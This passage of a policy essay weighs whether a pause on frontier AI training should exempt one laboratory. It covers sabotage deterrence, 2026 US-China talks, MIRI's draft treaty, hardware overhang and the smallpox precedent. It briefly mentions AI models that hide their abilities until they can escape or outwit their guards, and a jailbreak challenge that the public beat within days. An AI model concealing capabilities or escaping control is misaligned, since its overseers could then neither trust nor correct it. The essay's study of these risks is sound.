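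Excluded countries could begin by spying on the permitted project and secretly sabotaging its training runs. If that failed, they could attack the power or cooling systems of its data centres, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think this threat already exists and should discourage any country from seeking an AI monopoly. They recommend building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance what would provoke an attack.

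A national monopoly is the kind of project that rivals are most likely to sabotage. Sabotage would also be easier if all the project's chips were in one place, whereas today a rival would have to disrupt several companies.

But the threat of sabotage may be less reliable than the nuclear threat. A rival would have to know when the project was getting dangerous, and AI has no clear equivalent of a nuclear test. Destroying a data centre would not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Sabotage can also make the target more determined. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more effort into a secret weapons programme.

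A multinational project would be more dangerous to attack, because bombing a data centre in the Netherlands would anger the Dutch and all their partners. That might deter China without making it feel safer. To reduce China's motive for sabotage, the members would have to let China see how fast the project was moving and give it some say in what happened next. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would begin without China, so it might provoke sabotage almost as much as an American project would. MAGIC, with China as a full member, would lower the danger more, although Chinese staff could sabotage it from inside.

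### What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and warn each other about accidents, but not to limit training.

The United States and China made their first notable agreement on AI in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons (KIOS, *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*, 2024). In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start talks between their governments about AI.

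The details came in September, when Xi visited Washington. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. "SI" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the title doesn't limit the talks to superintelligence. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two measures. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

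Bessent leads the talks for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China. Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could one day help governments decide when to trigger a conditional pause, but neither side has promised to stop training a model that fails a test.

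After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military operation. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. In China's account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. Both statements are about how people use AI, so a country could follow them while training models as fast as it liked.

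### Who wants a pause?

In September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed a lead over China of at least a year and told reporters he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News. That refusal makes a joint laboratory even less likely than a joint pause. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted reasonable safety rules for AI, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. But he told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran.

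China supports international rules more readily but doesn't want to slow down either. When American executives called for a slower pace in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). He later said China wanted the United Nations to have a central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

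In December Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises the Chinese government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, adds that Gao wanted regulators to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. Gao's remarks are weaker evidence than the ministry's because he is an adviser, but they support the same conclusion.

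The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt advanced AI in the United States and direct the country to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence projects elsewhere, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Other lawmakers in Congress have proposed weaker measures. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model posed a catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models.

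On November 22 Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", VOA reported. Republicans had lost ground in that month's midterm elections, which may help bills to pause AI development get a hearing. But Trump could veto a pause, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress.

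## Should anyone be exempt from a pause?

People who want a total pause would object to an exemption even with perfect inspections and fair voting rules. They believe nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than humans, so it makes no difference who builds one. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, compares this to alchemy, since an international team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any more than one alchemist can. The page accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

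Suppose the law sets a compute threshold and exempts one laboratory from it. If training above the threshold is safe, companies, armies and hospitals will want to do it too, and the government will have no safety reason to refuse. If it isn't safe, the laboratory shouldn't do it either. An exemption also makes it harder to persuade other countries that such training is too dangerous for them.

Even Miotti, who helped to design MAGIC, now makes a similar argument. He wrote in Persuasion, an online magazine, that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, developing a technology that could overpower every government, and he didn't mention an exempt laboratory.

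The dilemma assumes that a training run is equally dangerous whoever carries it out. The risk of dangerous work often depends on who does it, though. A specialised laboratory can handle the Ebola virus fairly safely, for example, but a school can't. Similarly, an isolated AI laboratory might prevent theft and misuse, and a developer without rivals might take time to investigate a warning sign. But these precautions only work if people can contain the system, so it wouldn't matter much who trained a model that could outwit its guards. The dilemma is therefore a strong argument against letting anyone build superintelligence, but a weaker one against letting a laboratory build something slightly better than today's best model. Nobody knows where between those two levels of capability the danger begins.

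### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025, shows what a pause with no exempt developer might look like. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Members would assume that anyone who exceeded the treaty's training limits without permission was trying to build such a system.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
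|---|---|
| Training above the upper threshold | Banned, except for particular purposes that the treaty's technical body considers safe |
| Training between the two thresholds | Needs American and Chinese approval, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Training below the lower threshold | Allowed without approval |
| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring of all but small groups of chips |
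| Making AI chips | Allowed under monitoring |
| AI for specific uses, such as medical diagnosis | Encouraged |
| Research into much stronger or more efficient general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, or better AI chips | Monitored or banned |

The research rules would bar members from funding, teaching or publishing banned research, or hosting it on their territory. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work.

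The agreement has no end date. Members would review it every three years, and the pause could last for decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the others could use that time to make sure it didn't keep the capacity to build superintelligence. In practice, the departing country would have to give up its large chip clusters.

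No developer would be exempt under the draft. Armies and intelligence agencies might get less intrusive inspections, but they would have to obey the same limits. Universities would have to obey them too, and MIRI says monitoring would start at about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. The technical body could test other developers' models, but the draft doesn't require it to build its own.

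The exceptions depend on the purpose of a training run, so a company and a hospital could both apply to train a large medical model. This is fairer than naming one permitted developer. But officials would have to decide whether a run was safe before anyone knew what the model could do. An exception would be easier to justify for a narrow system that reads X-rays than for a general-purpose model that its developer describes as medical.

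### What could an exempt laboratory learn?

Under a total pause, researchers could study only existing models and fairly small new ones. An exempt laboratory could study stronger models, which might have faults that weaker ones don't. Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems. They see this as a reason to stop, because people might not survive the first failure, while supporters of an exemption want to approach such systems carefully, because they think nobody will learn how to solve the problems otherwise.

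Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. If he is right, an exempt laboratory could do useful safety work, but researchers could also spend the first years of a pause studying the models they already have, which somewhat weakens the case for an exemption. An exemption would become more valuable once they had stopped learning from those models.

The laboratory could also increase the size of its training runs gradually. Suppose that models become dangerous at some threshold between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP, which is equally likely to be above or below 10^27. A laboratory that goes from 10^26 to 10^27 has a 50% chance of crossing the threshold, however many steps it takes. But if each run is at most twice as large as the last, the first dangerous model will use less than twice the threshold amount of computation. With a single tenfold jump, it could use almost ten times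 that amount. Small steps help if a barely dangerous model makes mistakes that people notice and survive, but not if it hides its abilities until it can escape.

Some researchers hope that AI can do much of the alignment research, and an exempt laboratory could build models for this purpose. Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to rely on that. Early models might not be able to solve alignment quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The researchers would also need a way to get honest work from a model before they knew how to make it trustworthy. If Anyone Builds It suggests investing in making adult humans more intelligent instead, which would avoid that problem but might take a very long time.

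A laboratory with no rivals could stop without being overtaken, as long as the ban on everyone else held. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that its managers would be unlikely to stop, because they would have to reject thousands of proposals over decades while scientists promised them a cure for cancer. It gives two examples of people who went ahead after repeated delays. Staff at Chernobyl attempted their safety test in 1982, 1984 and 1985 before the 1986 attempt that destroyed the reactor. That same year, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays in quick succession, and it broke apart soon after lift-off.

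These examples show that delay can be embarrassing, but people don't always give in. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, who reviewed new medicines for the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide despite pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. Kelsey worked for a regulator and had no medicine of her own to launch. An exempt laboratory should likewise have to get permission for each larger run from people who don't work there and whose careers don't depend on its success.

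### Would an exemption prevent a sudden jump?

Factories could keep making AI chips during a total pause, as MIRI's draft allows. Companies would use many of the new chips to run existing models, but could switch them to training once the pause ended. The first new models might then be far more capable than anything researchers had studied. This danger is called hardware overhang, and some people think an exempt laboratory would reduce it by continuing to train larger models.

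A simple example shows how much it might help. Call the computation in the largest training run before the pause 1 unit, and suppose that:

- The hardware available for a single run doubles every year, so after five years it could perform a run of 32 units.
- An exempt laboratory controls an eighth of that hardware, enough for a run of 4 units.
- Without the laboratory, better methods make each unit of computation 1.5 times as effective over the five years.
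- The laboratory's own methods make each unit 10 times as effective.

Multiplying the computation by the effectiveness of the methods gives a rough measure of how strong a model could be.

| Policy | Strongest model trained during the pause | Strongest model a company could train afterwards | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total pause | 1 | 32 × 1.5 = 48 | 48-fold |
| Exempt laboratory that keeps its methods secret | 4 × 10 = 40 | 32 × 1.5 = 48 | 1.2-fold |
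| Exempt laboratory whose methods leak | 4 × 10 = 40 | 32 × 10 = 320 | 8-fold |

The exempt laboratory makes the jump smaller in both cases because researchers have already studied a much stronger model. But if its methods leak, companies can build a model almost seven times as strong as they could after a total pause. In this example, the leak happens when the pause ends. An earlier leak could help someone build a dangerous model during the pause.

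The laboratory also doesn't use up the idle hardware. Chips are still there after a training run, and in the example the laboratory never controls the other seven-eighths. Its main contribution is experience with stronger models, which is useful to others only if it shares what it learns about controlling them.

If governments raised the limit slowly, they could avoid most of the jump without exempting anyone. A limit that started at 1 unit and doubled every six months would take two and a half years to reach 32. A commenter on the forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* agreed that lifting every limit at once would make a sudden leap in AI more likely, but said that nobody was proposing this.

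But a gradual exit requires the agreement to survive until the end. If it collapsed during a crisis, companies and armies might start the largest training runs they could. MIRI's draft would reduce this danger somewhat by restricting research into better chips. Scher and colleagues also considered stopping the production of AI chips, which would do more to prevent an overhang, but they wanted people to keep the benefits of using existing AI.

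### The last two stocks of smallpox

Smallpox is a precedent for letting only a few laboratories handle something dangerous. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of the disease after an infection linked to a laboratory in her building. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated two years later. Other laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, and since the 1980s only two have officially kept the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO inspects both, and an expert committee reviews their research.

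The exemption was supposed to be temporary. In 1996 WHO's member states agreed that the laboratories should destroy the virus in June 1999. They later postponed this until 2002 at the latest, then let the laboratories keep the virus for research without a fixed deadline, and both still have it. Supporters of keeping it point to its use in developing tests and medicines, such as the antiviral drug tecovirimat, which the United States approved in 2018. Opponents argue that scientists no longer need the live virus and that an accident could bring the disease back.

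This arrangement has probably been much safer than letting dozens of laboratories keep their samples. But it didn't guarantee that only the official holders had the virus, or that they used it only for research. The Soviet Union, which had helped lead the campaign against smallpox, secretly developed the virus as a weapon. In 2014 workers in Maryland found forgotten vials of it in a storage room. Four years later, Canadian scientists reported that they had made the related horsepox virus from DNA ordered by post, which suggested that someone could recreate smallpox without either official stock.

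An exemption is riskier for AI than for smallpox. The two laboratories study a virus that doctors already understand and have a vaccine against. A permitted AI developer would build new systems with unknown abilities, and might have no equivalent of a vaccine. Smallpox is therefore a better precedent for letting a laboratory keep a dangerous existing model for research than for letting it train stronger ones. The United States and Russia can also tolerate each other's smallpox stocks more easily because neither expects to gain much by getting ahead. If the United States and China each had an exempt AI laboratory, they could still race to build stronger systems.

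### How could a partial pause end?

The smallpox exemption had a deadline, but the WHO's member states kept postponing it. A partial pause could last just as long, especially if the permitted developer's owners profited or gained power from it. The rule would therefore need to specify who could end the pause, what evidence they would need, and who could train frontier AI afterwards.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for such conditions in earlier treaties on weapons, climate change and the ozone layer. None listed achievements that would end the whole treaty. They mostly explained how a dissatisfied member could leave. Finke then considered what could end an agreement that limited training computation among the NATO countries and China. The ratings in the table are Finke's, and the last column applies the conditions to a partial pause.

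| Condition for relaxing the limit | How well it would show that the danger had passed | How easily members could check it | Problem under a partial pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Excluded companies could prepare to start huge runs the next day |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | The permitted developer could hide its own |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | If the permitted developer is an international body, it meets the condition on the first day |
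| Enough progress in safety research and wider preparation | High | Medium | The permitted developer would produce much of the evidence and might want to keep its monopoly |

The naval treaty of 1922 shows why a fixed end date can be a problem. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and by the time the treaty expired at the end of 1936, Japanese engineers had spent two years designing ships of more than 60,000 tons.

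Progress in safety research would be the most informative condition but also the hardest to define. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of about 3,000 hours trying to make a model give harmful answers, and nobody found a way to get them in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A council of experts that ended a pause after the first test would have made a serious mistake.

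Scher and colleagues quote a late-2025 public statement that sets two conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence: broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Their own suggestions include years of success in solving alignment problems, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. So they don't permanently rule out something like MAGIC, but they want most of the safety evidence before such a laboratory starts work. Supporters of an exemption think the laboratory is needed to produce that evidence.

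Finke would leave the detailed conditions until later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. Member countries would have to approve them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

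This plan gives an advantage to whichever country is least worried, because the limits end unless the members agree to keep them. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the limits continue until the United States and China both agree to change them, though either country could withdraw. In a partial pause, that rule would let a country that owned the permitted developer keep its monopoly by refusing every change.

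The decision-makers might also have a personal reason to end a pause early. A commenter on *Shut it down vs controlled takeoff*, another forum post, points out that most people in power are over 50 and could well die before a long pause ends. Some might accept more risk in the hope that superintelligence would find treatments in time to save them.

If the evidence was good enough, governments could open frontier training to licensed companies in stages. The permitted developer would first train a model of a certain size, and outside inspectors would study it for perhaps a year. Licensed companies could then train models of that size while the permitted developer moved on to the next size. This would partly resolve the dilemma, because other developers could eventually do whatever the permitted developer had shown to be safe. But a model of the same size trained by different methods might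 be less safe, so companies might have to use the permitted developer's methods, and sharing those would make leaks more likely.

Governments could also set an end date for the exemption but not for the general limit. The limit would continue until members agreed to raise it, while the permitted developer's exclusive right would expire after, say, five years unless members renewed it. If they couldn't agree on either, the permitted developer would have to stop as well, and the partial pause would become a total one. This would give the developer's owners a reason to offer other countries better terms before the five years were over.
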